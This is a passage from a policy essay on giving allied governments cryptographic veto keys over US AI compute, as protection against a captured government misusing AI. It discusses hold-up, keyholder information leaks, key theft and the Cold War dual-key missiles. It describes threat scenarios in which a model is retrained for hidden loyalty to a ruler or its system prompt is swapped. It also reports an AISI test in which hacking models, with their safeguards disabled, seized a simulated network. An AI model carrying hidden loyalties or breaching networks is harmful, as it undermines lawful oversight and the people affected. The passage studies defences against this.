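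Forethought concedes in another footnote that the United States might not accept switches that all the founders can reach. In a milder variant, each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. No ally would need another's consent, and none could hold up the rest of the project, but a captured government would keep all its chips.

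### Turkey's price for admitting Sweden

The calculations model wrongful refusals as occasional lapses. But an ally may also refuse deliberately, withholding a signature the others need until they grant it something unrelated. This tactic, known as hold-up, is a familiar problem in alliances that require unanimity.

MPR News' *Turkey's parliament votes to let Sweden join NATO* (2024) notes that NATO can admit a new member only if every existing member approves. Sweden applied in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and waited about 20 months for Turkey's approval. President Erdoğan linked his approval to an American sale of F-16 fighter jets, and also urged Canada and other allies to lift their arms embargoes, as Daily Sabah reported. The Biden administration supported the sale, but important members of Congress refused to back it until Turkey approved the application.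 The administration never formally tied the sale to Sweden, but Global Voices' *Turkey's sweet F-16s deal* (2024) cites a New York Times report that Secretary of State Antony Blinken said at least three times in a year that Turkey would not get the jets unless it approved Sweden.

The exchange took four days. Turkey's parliament voted for Sweden's NATO membership on 23 January 2024. The next day, President Biden wrote to congressional leaders that he would begin the formal process for the sale once Turkey had finished, and Erdoğan gave his approval on 25 January, according to JURIST's *Türkiye formally endorses Sweden NATO membership after Erdogan approves parliamentary ratification* (2024). On 26 January, the State Department notified Congress of a $23 billion sale, hours after Turkey deposited its ratification document in Washington, according to an Associated Press report in PBS's *U.S.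 approves sale of fighter jets to Turkey and Greece* (2024). The package covered 40 new aircraft and upgrades for 79 old ones.

The order of events leaves little doubt that this was a trade. Turkey stopped blocking Sweden's NATO membership when Washington stopped withholding the jets. How much Turkey gained is harder to judge, because the White House already favoured the sale. Meduza's *Biden administration approves sale of F-16s to Turkey* (2024) cites CNN's description of the jets as one of the administration's key tools for pressing Turkey.

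A veto on compute would be easier to exploit. Sweden needed Turkey's approval to join NATO but had no F-16s to offer, so the United States had to offer them. With compute, the country seeking approval would itself control most of what its allies might ask for, from fighter jets to lower tariffs. Sweden could also wait 20 months, whereas a data centre operator whose licence expired within days would have an urgent reason to meet an ally's demands.

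### Hungary's vetoes and the money it wanted

Many EU decisions on foreign policy and money need every member state's agreement, and Orbán used his veto more freely than Erdoğan used his in NATO. In December 2025 he agreed with the other leaders to lend Ukraine €90 billion. Early in 2026 he withdrew his support and demanded that cheap Russian oil flow again through Druzhba, a pipeline across Ukraine that a drone had damaged. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, called the veto unacceptable and a breach of good faith (*Hongarije trekt blokkade in*, in the Dutch newspaper Metro, 2026), but Orbán kept it in place.

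On 12 April Viktor Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar. Ten days later, with the pipeline repaired and the oil flowing, Hungary lifted its veto. A spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry told CBS News that the delay had left some defence projects short of money or not started (*Hungary drops veto, clearing path for $106 billion EU loan to Ukraine*). The loan became final on 23 April, along with a package of sanctions on Russia that had been stuck for months.

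Orbán got his oil, but he had also just lost power, so it is unclear which ended the veto. A longer dispute suggests that the election mattered. Hungary had blocked €6.6 billion from the European Peace Facility, a fund that repays member states for weapons they send to Ukraine, for more than two years, according to Radio Svoboda's *ЄС може розблокувати 6,6 млрд євро для України*. *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that Hungary lifted that block on 5 June, a few weeks after Magyar took office, though the member states still had to give final approval.

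The EU was meanwhile withholding money from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts. On 13 December 2023 the European Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reforms were good enough, which made about €10.2 billion available. Freund (2025) points out in *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins* that the decision came hours before a summit at which Orbán dropped his veto on opening membership talks with Ukraine. The timing is suspicious, though Freund is not a neutral source, since he is a member of the European Parliament who helped start a lawsuit over the payment.

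Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision and accused the Commission of misusing its powers. In February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who gives the court independent advice, agreed that the court should annul it, because the Commission had released the money before the reforms were in force and without explaining why. But she found the charge of misuse insufficiently substantiated, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026). The Commission may have released the €10.2 billion in exchange for a vote, but this remains unproven. Her opinion does not bind the court, and the legal journal eucrim's page *Case C-225/24* lists an opinion but no judgment.

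The payments of late 2026 look more like a reward for reform. On 13 October the member states ended the restrictions they had imposed in 2022 over corruption, after Magyar's government strengthened the anti-corruption authority and tightened the rules on public contracts. The Hungarian financial site Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) explains that this freed €4.2 billion, all that Hungary could still recover of an original €6.3 billion. About €2.2 billion more remained frozen over academic freedom. On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a separate €10 billion payment, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

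The EU and the United States could both bargain with a hold-out because each had something the hold-out wanted. Hungary could not veto the freezing of its own funds, since that decision needed only a qualified majority of member states. Washington would have many similar ways to put pressure on an ally that abused a compute veto. But a captured US government could use the same pressure against an ally that was refusing for the right reason.

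### Ways to lower the price of a signature

Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that a group of states able to block the system could use this power to win a fairer share of AI's benefits or higher safety standards, which might be a reason to keep some hold-up. The argument reasonably supports bargaining power for several states acting together, but only weakly supports letting one state stop everybody's work over a pipeline.

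Under their main remedy, a majority can extend the current rules, so one hold-out can block a change but cannot shut anything down. With five allies, though, three would have to refuse an extension to stop a captured government, whether or not the United States also had a vote. The chance of stopping an abusive request would fall to the 16.3 per cent in the table. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a few approvers could agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of their own data centres. Chips that report which version of the rules they are running would make this harder, unless the owner claimed that some had been lost in transit.

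Requiring a second refusal sacrifices less protection and limits the power of a lone hold-out. If one of the five allies refuses every request until somebody pays it, nothing runs under the one-refusal rule. Under the two-refusal rule, a lawful request fails only if one of the other four also refuses, which happens 7.8 per cent of the time. The hold-out therefore has very little leverage unless it can find a partner. Hungary and Turkey were both stalling Sweden's application, so a two-refusal rule would not have let Sweden in any sooner. In the dispute over the Druzhba pipeline, Orbán had a possible partner in Slovakia, which relied on the same oil.

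Treaty drafters could instead limit the grounds for refusal to, for example, a cancelled election or a defied court order. Orbán's demand for oil would have failed such a test. But a cleverer ally would cite a permitted reason and hide its real one, and the lawsuit over the €10.2 billion shows how hard it is to prove a motive even when the timing is suggestive. Someone would also have to judge the reasons quickly. The advocate general gave her opinion 26 months after the Commission's decision, and a monthly licence would have come up for renewal 26 times in that period.

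A court might also decline to rule. In June 2024 the committee that runs the European Peace Facility excluded Hungary from a vote on sending profits from frozen Russian assets to Ukraine's armed forces, on the grounds that Hungary had abstained on an earlier decision about the same money. Hungary sued, and in September 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over political or strategic choices in foreign policy (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24*, 2026). A captured American government could look for a similar reason to disqualify its most stubborn keyholder, and that ally might have no court willing to hear its complaint.

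Deadlines would prevent a delay like Turkey's, in which a government neither approves nor finally refuses, but the rules would have to say whether silence counts as consent or refusal. For the last step of the Ukraine loan, the EU used a written procedure in which states had to object by a set hour and silence counted as consent. This suits lawful business, but in a capture it would let a frightened ally approve a usurper's licence by doing nothing. If silence counted as refusal, Washington would have to get each ally to sign, which is harder than persuading it to keep quiet, but the risk of an accidental shutdown would return.

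As a compromise, any one ally could pause the clusters for two weeks, and the pause would become a lasting stop only if a second ally joined it in that time. With the same p and q, an abusive request would lead to at least a pause 83.2 per cent of the time, and an ally holding out for a price could threaten at most a two-week delay. Lawful governments would still face about one pause a year, so each ally might have to be limited to one pause every year or two. A captured government would use the two weeks to pressure the other four allies.

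## What keyholders must be told, and how that weakens security

Suppose an American company asks five allied governments to license 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. The company could make the same request to train its next commercial model or to retrain an existing one to put the president's orders above the law. A licence like the one in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) limits only the amount of computation, so the allies would have no other information for judging the request.

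An ally that has to judge the request needs to know more about it, but its officials can leak what they learn, and hackers can steal it from their computers. Sastry and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that veto-holders have to know the relevant features of a training run, some of which are commercially or personally sensitive, so the information they receive would have to be "very carefully scoped".

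### What a useful request would contain

To help an ally recognise a seizure of power, a request would have to cover at least the six items below.

| Item | What secure hardware might confirm | What a spy would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which registered machines are running the job | Which agencies and companies use frontier AI |
| Purpose | Nothing directly | Commercial and military plans |
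| Scale | The number of chips and operations | How much a rival must spend to catch up |
| Model | That the same model is running as last month | Little, if the request contains only a fingerprint |
| Access rights | Which accounts may log in, but not who uses them | Whom to bribe or blackmail |
| Safety results | That a certain test gave a certain result | The model's weaknesses |

No chip can check who is giving the orders or why, so the allies would need their embassies and spies to find out. Scher and Thiergart also think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could verify a wide range of claims about AI projects, although talking would be much riskier after a capture.

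The technical items are easier to check without revealing the model. Most checks rely on a hash, a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, so an ally that has a model's hash can tell whether the same model is still running without holding a copy. Microsoft already offers something similar to its cloud customers. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of a model, its supporting software and its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). An ally could use this method to detect that somebody had replaced a model's standing instructions with ones that favoured the president.

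Checking a training run takes more work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing the run into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers over some of the training steps, and recording hashes for each block. A checker loads one block into a secure processor, confirms that it matches the recorded hashes, and repeats the calculation to see whether the result matches within a small numerical tolerance. This might expose a developer that trained a model differently from what it told the allies. To check the scale of training, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre account for its chip-hours and show that too few remain for a large secret run.

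Safety results would be the most valuable information for keyholders if the tests could find hidden loyalties. Scher and Thiergart describe how two governments could test a model inside secure hardware that runs only code both have approved, so that neither sees the other's secrets, and then confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But they warn that the science of testing models is still in its early stages, so an ally should not be greatly reassured if a model passes a test for hidden loyalties today.

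Military work is the hardest to fit into such a request, because it involves the secrets the United States would least want to share and is also what a coup plotter would most want to use. If classified projects were exempt, a government under the plotter's control could avoid scrutiny by classifying everything. The allies might accept a fixed quota of chips for secret work, too small to run a whole administration, but the number the Pentagon needs might also be enough to carry out a coup.

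To use a veto against capture, allies mainly need to notice changes, such as a new operator, a longer list of people with unrestricted access, or different standing instructions. They do not need to judge whether a new training method is safe. Much of the other evidence, such as a cancelled election or a defied court order, would be public. A monthly request could therefore consist mostly of hashes and a list of changes, with more detail only if an ally asked. This would keep most secrets from the allies, but they would miss a plot already under way when they approved their first request.

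### One breach or five

If the chips need signatures from all five allies, a thief who steals one ally's signing key cannot start a training run. He may still be able to stop one if he controls the signing computer, because he can destroy the key or shut the computer down. A copy of the key is not enough, since the real keyholder can keep signing. An ally that discovers a theft may also have to stop signing until it has a new key. If each ally has an off-switch it can use alone, a thief who successfully imitates one ally can turn the chips off.

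Model weights encrypted with a split key are safe until a thief collects enough pieces to rebuild the key. Information that all five allies receive is much more exposed, because a spy has to get into only one of their offices and will choose the one with the worst security.

If each of five keyholders has a 3 per cent chance of a breach in any year, and breaches are independent, the chance that none is breached that year is 0.97⁵, or 85.9 per cent. The chance that at least one is breached is therefore 14.1 per cent, and the chance that all five are breached is 0.03⁵.

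| What the thief wants | Holders he must breach | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| To read what all five allies know, or to block a licence | Any one | 14.1% |
| To rebuild a key when three of five pieces are enough | Any three | About 1 in 3,900 |
| To forge an approval that needs all five signatures | All five | About 2.4 in 100 million |

Adding keyholders makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. With nine holders, the number of founders in the Intelsat plan, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 24 per cent. The risk also grows over time, because nobody can take back a secret once a rival has it. With five holders, the chance of at least one breach over ten years is 78 per cent.

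The allies could lower this risk by letting one joint office read the full requests and send only its conclusions to the five governments. If that office also had a 3 per cent chance of a breach, the risk of a leak would fall by almost four-fifths. But each government would rely on somebody else's judgement, and a captured American government would need to deceive only one office.

### Two atomic spies and a permit office

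The joint British and American project to build the atomic bomb shows how damaging a single breach can be. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British subject, went to America with the British scientific mission in 1943. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. British security officers had cleared him more than once. He confessed only in January 1950, and his arrest helped end talks on restoring full atomic cooperation between the two countries.

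Donald Maclean's case is even closer to an allied veto. Maclean was a British diplomat in Washington and a Soviet agent. In 1947 he became a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, through which the United States, Britain and Canada managed their atomic partnership. He saw papers on cooperation and uranium supplies because his government had a say in both. A government with a say over American compute would need officials in similar jobs.

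Neither man could have launched or disabled a weapon, but both did damage by reading documents and passing on what they learned. Excluding the allies would have left Soviet intelligence with fewer sources and less confirmation of each source's reports. It would not have kept the bomb's secrets from Soviet spies, because Americans were also passing them on, including Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos.

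A recent breach in Canada involved an office much like the one an allied veto would need. On 25 November 2026 the foreign ministry learned that hackers had broken into the online system through which companies apply for permits to export controlled goods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents* reports that the breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations. Companies submitted more than 5,700 permits through the system in 2025, nearly 3,500 of them for munitions, according to Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*. The ministry's 1 December update did not say whether the hackers had copied anything, but the defence minister said data had been stolen, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026).

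Other likely keyholders have also suffered cyberattacks. Attackers using AI tools disrupted Britain's pensions department in November and the European Commission in October, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). Canada did not link those attacks to the one on its own government. The United States can hardly criticize its allies' security. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* mentions intrusions that affected a platform the CIA and two other intelligence bodies use to search public information, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said they had not disrupted classified systems.

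None of these reports describes the theft of a signing key from a vault. The Canadian breach is most relevant to the security of the information in a request, because American companies would also need an online system, or something like it, to send requests to the allies.

### Why several allies could fall together

The figure of 2.4 in 100 million depends heavily on the breaches being independent. Suppose each holder still has a 3 per cent chance of a breach, but one percentage point of that comes from a flaw in a product that all five use, which would expose them all at once. The chance that at least one is breached falls to 10.6 per cent, but the chance that all five are breached rises to about 1 in 100, more than 400,000 times the original estimate. A shared weakness therefore does the most harm to protections that require several separate thefts.

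Governments use much of the same software. In October 2026, Canada took some websites offline to repair two flaws in the programming language PHP that affected websites around the world, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. Five allies could run their signing offices separately and still buy the same operating system or the same model of secure key-storage device.

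If the American government were captured from within, it would be the most likely to steal from the keyholders and unusually well placed to do so. American intelligence agencies are among the most capable in the world and work closely with those of Britain, Canada and Australia. Many allied governments also depend on American software and cloud services, and a captured government could press the suppliers to help it break into their systems.

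An attacker could also use the AI models that the veto is supposed to restrain. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of such models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with separate corporate, management and research sections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

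GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, attempts on five similar networks would cost $840, and they could all start on the same morning. Human hackers are scarce and expensive, so they would probably have to attack a few targets at a time. This is one reason breaches at different governments used to be closer to independent.

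The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, but a captured government could presumably order a developer to do the same. The models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password, and the testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates these secrets from the rest of the computer. The result is therefore cause for concern about ordinary office networks but weak evidence about keys in dedicated hardware.

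Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks unaided. According to Help Net Security, he also expects that models with comparable skills will probably be free to download during 2027. By then, many attackers besides a captured superpower could try to steal what the allies know.

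### Drones against data centres

An enemy who cannot break into a site may be able to destroy it. The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026 damaged the buildings, cut the power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Brookings lists defences such as reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defence, but notes that they are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. A treaty with the host country can't guarantee a building's safety either.

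Allies that host clusters would have to accept this risk, and they would lose their leverage if the clusters were destroyed. A signing office is far easier to protect because it can fit into a few rooms underground. But if licences expire and every ally must sign, losing one office has the same effect as a refusal. Russia or China could then halt American frontier AI by destroying one small office in an allied capital, or just by cutting off its communications.

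Every ally therefore needs a second signing site, which also gives thieves a second place to steal its key. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of being out of action when a licence is due. With one site per ally, there is a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one of the five allies cannot sign. A second site for each reduces this to about 0.05 per cent. If each site also has a 3 per cent yearly chance of a breach, the second sites make the theft of all five keys about 30 times more likely, but the yearly chance is still only 7 in 10 million. The second site is worth having, provided that one attack cannot disable both.

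### Guarding the keys and replacing them

Signing keys are easier to guard than most other secrets in the scheme. An ally can generate its private key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key. A hacker who controls the computer connected to it may get it to sign something but cannot copy the key. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that decades of experience with cryptography show a key can sign 100 million times without anyone extracting it. He knew of no equally reliable way to protect the weights of a model that people can use over the internet.

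How often the allies sign also affects how well they can protect the key. If they approve one set of rules every few months, they can keep the module offline in a vault and carry the rules to it by hand. Petrie's design needs far more signatures, so it requires machines that are constantly connected. Those machines should hold only short-lived keys authorised by the module in the vault.

Vetting is a weaker protection, as Fuchs showed. After Edward Snowden leaked American surveillance secrets in 2013, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive decisions, according to AI Frontiers. The same rule would stop a single rogue official from signing a licence, but it would not stop another Fuchs or Maclean from reading a document and remembering it. The best protection against such a spy is to show each official as little as possible.

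Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, stops a patient thief from collecting them one by one. Suppose two governments hold R and K − R as their pieces of a decryption key K. They can pick a new random number S and change the pieces to R + S and K − R − S, which still add up to K. A thief who stole R last year and K − R − S this year gets only K − S, which is useless to him unless he knows S. The same method works for five holders. Suppose each has a 3 per cent chance of a breach every year. If they never change their pieces, a thief has about a 1 in 800 chance of collecting all five within ten years. If they change them every year and destroy the old ones, that chance falls to about 1 in 4 million.

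Signing keys are harder to rotate. The public key in Petrie's chips is permanent, so the allies could not replace it if the matching private key were stolen, and the thief could use that private key for as long as the chips lasted. A captured government could also block any message that cancelled the stolen key, just as it could block a "stop" message. It would be safer to keep the permanent key in the vault and use it to authorise working keys that expire after a few weeks. The chips would then stop accepting a stolen working key once it expired, even if no message about the theft reached them.

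The allies would also have to practise losing a key. Canada restored its permit system in three days, but the European Commission took four weeks to restore most of the applications it had shut down. A one-week licence would outlast a three-day interruption but would expire during a four-week one, unless another site could take over. Officials need to test recovery times and the backup site in an exercise, when a failure would not disrupt any data centre.

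They would also need to agree beforehand on who can approve a replacement key. If Washington could do so alone, a captured US government could falsely claim that hackers had stolen a stubborn ally's key and replace it with one of its own. The chips should therefore accept a new key only if several other allies have signed it, after speaking directly to the government that supposedly lost the old one.

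## Two-key missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, 1958–1963

By 1962 the United States had placed 105 nuclear missiles in three allied countries: 60 Thors in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 Jupiters in Turkey. The host governments held physical keys under a "dual key" arrangement, which required both the host and the United States to act before a missile could be used. This is one of the closest precedents for an allied veto over compute, but the missiles stood on allied soil and made up only a small part of the American arsenal.

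### British missiles with American warheads

The Thor missile's range of 1,500 miles was too short to reach the Soviet Union from America, so Washington needed sites closer to its targets. President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed in principle in March 1957 to put missiles in Britain. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains that political pressure at home made the British government unwilling to let American servicemen man the sites. The Royal Air Force (RAF) would therefore operate the missiles, while American atomic law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads. The United States would pay the dollar costs, and Britain set aside £10 million to build the sites.

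After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October, Washington wanted to deploy the missiles quickly, which improved Britain's bargaining position. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the government used this advantage while the Labour opposition complained that ministers knew too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and had too little control over them. British negotiators asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any missiles that might later go to American bases in the country. This was a modest request compared with the right of consent Britain had held until 1948 over American use of the atomic bomb. By late January 1958 the two sides had a draft technical agreement that gave each of them a key.

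The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), dated 22 February, sets out the main terms of the deployment, called Project Emily. Britain would own the missiles once the RAF could man and operate them, but the warheads would remain in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Launching would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments", which would decide "in the light of the circumstances at the time" and with regard to Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

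Six days earlier, Macmillan had asked for the phrase about circumstances. Washington had made a reference to Article 5 a condition of the deal, and the American draft gave the treaty more prominence, which could have made it awkward for a British government to refuse once a war had begun. Macmillan's version put the circumstances before the treaty, which left slightly more room to refuse.

The published notes commit both governments to decide together but do not mention the keys. The keys meant that neither government had to trust the other to keep that commitment.

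### From a decision to a launch

The RAF based the Thors around Driffield, Hemswell, Feltwell and North Luffenham. Each main base had four satellite stations, making 20 sites with three missiles each. A Thor warhead had a yield of 1.44 megatons, about a hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Deployment was complete by April 1960.

A launch required both governments to agree, and it was unclear how they could do so in time. Macmillan told the House of Commons that the missiles would have restrictions similar to those on American bombers in Britain. An MP named Beswick asked how the governments could decide before the weapons went into action, and Macmillan replied, "That is another problem," according to the UK Parliament record. In an *Aide Memoire* of May 1958, the British government proposed a procedure that would fit within the warning time expected from radar. It conceded that the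 two countries would need a different procedure once ballistic missiles became the main threat and shortened the warning.

Once the governments had agreed, each would send its own order, and both orders were required. The American order went from Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range nuclear bombers, through the 7th Air Division to the squadrons. The British order went from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command.

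George Stalker, a former RAF launch control officer, told Twigge and Scott how the 15-minute countdown worked. The crew first checked the equipment and target data. They then rolled back the shelter, raised the missile and entered the target. Next they loaded the fuel and checked the data and valves again. In the fourth phase they switched the missile to its own power and topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary. They received the authenticated launch codes only in the fifth phase, then turned the keys and started the engine.

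Twigge and Scott's own summary, which differs slightly from Stalker's, says that the British officer's key started the launch sequence and the American officer's key armed the warhead. On either account, a Thor could not take off without the British key, and its warhead would have stayed unarmed without the American one.

The crew could also pause the countdown while the governments decided. They could hold a missile upright and unfuelled at eight minutes from launch, or fuelled at two minutes from launch. After two hours, the liquid oxygen in a fuelled missile would start to freeze its parts, and the crew would then need six hours to make it usable again. Only 15 missiles could be held fuelled at a time without risking putting the whole force out of action.

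### The warheads move onto the missiles

Under the first plan, American custodians would have stored the warheads away from the missiles and brought them out only when a crisis developed, a stronger safeguard than a key. Bringing them out would have taken 57 hours from the American base at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they were stored at the main Thor bases. Missiles with warheads already fitted could be ready in 15 minutes.

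British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so missiles with their warheads stored separately would have been nearly useless. The Air Ministry wanted the warheads fitted, and US Senator Stuart Symington threatened to complain to Congress about the slow response. In May 1960 the two governments decided to fit them.

This was difficult to reconcile with American custody. The Pentagon had assured Congress that it would keep nuclear weapons separate from the vehicles that carried them. Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, argued in a letter to Secretary of State Christian Herter that month that once a warhead was attached to another country's missile, "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". He pointed out that the ally also had a firing key and could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds.

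Even the key was unreliable at first. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the fault in every missile. Stalker recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", though apparently to improve it. Twigge and Scott think British crews could just possibly have armed their missiles without American consent. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American serviceman took part in a launch.

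Members of Anderson's committee toured NATO bases in Europe at the end of 1960 and found that American custody of shared weapons was often weak in practice. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy to require permissive action links, in this case coded electronic locks on the weapons themselves. A guard or a key-switch protects a bomb only while the people around it cooperate, but a coded lock still works after they have seized it, at least until they bypass it. The Thors never had these locks. But when the Kennedy administration promised Turkey new F-104 fighter-bombers in early 1963, it held back their nuclear bombs until the locks were ready, according to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

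### What the British key could stop

The Thors came closest to use during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On the morning of 27 October, Macmillan told the Chief of the Air Staff that he did not want Bomber Command alerted but did want it ready to act. Two hours later, Bomber Command raised its alert condition. Its commander, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, had the authority to do this without asking a politician.

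Cross had 59 of the 60 Thors ready to launch within 15 minutes, while the RAF normally kept 39 on standby. He apparently did not consult the Americans first, although their officers at the sites would have noticed. The political scientist Scott Sagan found no sign that senior leaders in Washington knew of the higher alert. The dual key therefore let each government block a launch, but not stop the other from raising the missiles' readiness.

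It also covered only a small part of the American arsenal. The United States had an estimated 5,000 nuclear warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, and the 60 two-key missiles in Britain were equal to 1.2 per cent of that number. British officers had no key to the other American nuclear weapons based in Britain. American nuclear bombers used British bases, and from March 1961 American submarines with Polaris missiles operated from Holy Loch in Scotland, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command, Control and Communications*.

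The two governments had announced in 1952 that using the bomber bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, describes that phrase as an escape clause. Almost the same words appear in the Thor agreement. An American president could have decided that the circumstances left no time to ask London and sent the bombers anyway, but he could not have launched the Thors without the British key.

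The British key could block a Thor launch, but it could not stop a war from starting elsewhere. On 26 October Kennedy promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic. Britain's military chiefs expected that the call "might take the form of information rather than consultation". Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that asking for more time then would change nothing and would convince Kennedy that Britain had wanted to "chicken out". If an American attack on Cuba had led to Soviet strikes on the Thor bases, the key would not have protected them.

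Macmillan suggested to Kennedy that Britain could immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision while the two superpowers negotiated, which might help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face. Britain could already have prevented their launch by refusing to turn its keys. But Macmillan wanted American agreement before making the offer publicly, and he dropped the idea when Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said the President thought it "not yet right". The Soviet Union gave way the next day. Britain had by then decided for its own reasons to retire the Thors, and the last ones left their sites in August 1963.

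The British key therefore guaranteed only that no Thor would launch from a British site without Britain's consent. Nobody knows whether Britain would have withheld consent in a war, because the Americans never asked for it.

### Who controlled the Jupiters

The Jupiters were similar to the Thors but had a different chain of command. Thor orders came through the British and American air forces, while the Jupiters were at the disposal of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general. According to Seydi's *Turkish-American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010), he could launch the missiles in Turkey only with the consent of both the American and Turkish governments. An Italian government review from early 1963 described a dual key that required the agreement of both the American and Italian governments. The United States held the warheads in both countries.

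The Italians had taken over all 30 of their missiles well before the crisis. A *History* of the Jupiter programme dates the transfer of the tenth and last three-missile launch position to the Italian Air Force to 20 June 1961.

Turkey was further behind. It had accepted its 15 missiles in October 1959, but the technical agreement provided for American crews to man them until Turkish crews were ready. According to another part of the *History*, all the positions had crews by April 1962. The transfer to Turkish crews appears to have only begun that October. Even Macmillan's office did not know whether the crews were Turkish or American, and his private secretary asked Bundy on 28 October.

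While Americans manned a launch site in Turkey, they controlled both the missile and the warhead, so Turkey had to rely on their promise to seek its consent. Turkey had a physical veto only where its own crews had taken over.

Washington was more worried about the opposite danger, an unauthorised launch. According to Twigge and Scott, the possibility of one from Turkey greatly concerned Kennedy and his senior officials at the height of the crisis. Kennedy also thought the missiles had little military value, and had told the British ambassador on 21 October that they were "more or less worthless".

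### A promise made without Turkey

On the evening of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Khrushchev had publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba.

The two men left different accounts. In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he had ruled out any such deal and said the decision belonged to NATO. The next sentence, in which he mentioned that the matter could be resolved satisfactorily in four or five months, is crossed out by hand. In his cable to Moscow, quoted in Awesome Stories' *The Secret Deal*, Dobrynin reported more directly that the President was ready to agree to withdraw the missiles in four to five months, but that public discussion of Turkey would cause him great difficulty.

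They met again on 30 October, and their accounts of that meeting also differ. In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy again denied any deal. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported that Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on removing the Turkish bases, on condition that nobody linked it to Cuba. Historians now accept that there was a secret deal. Kennedy had good reason to play it down in an official memorandum, and the missiles were removed roughly on the schedule he had given.

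Burr and Nuti count only nine American officials who knew at the time about the secret deal to withdraw the missiles from Turkey. Vice President Lyndon Johnson did not know, and neither did the Turkish and Italian governments. Khrushchev had not demanded the removal of the missiles in Italy, but removing them too made the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

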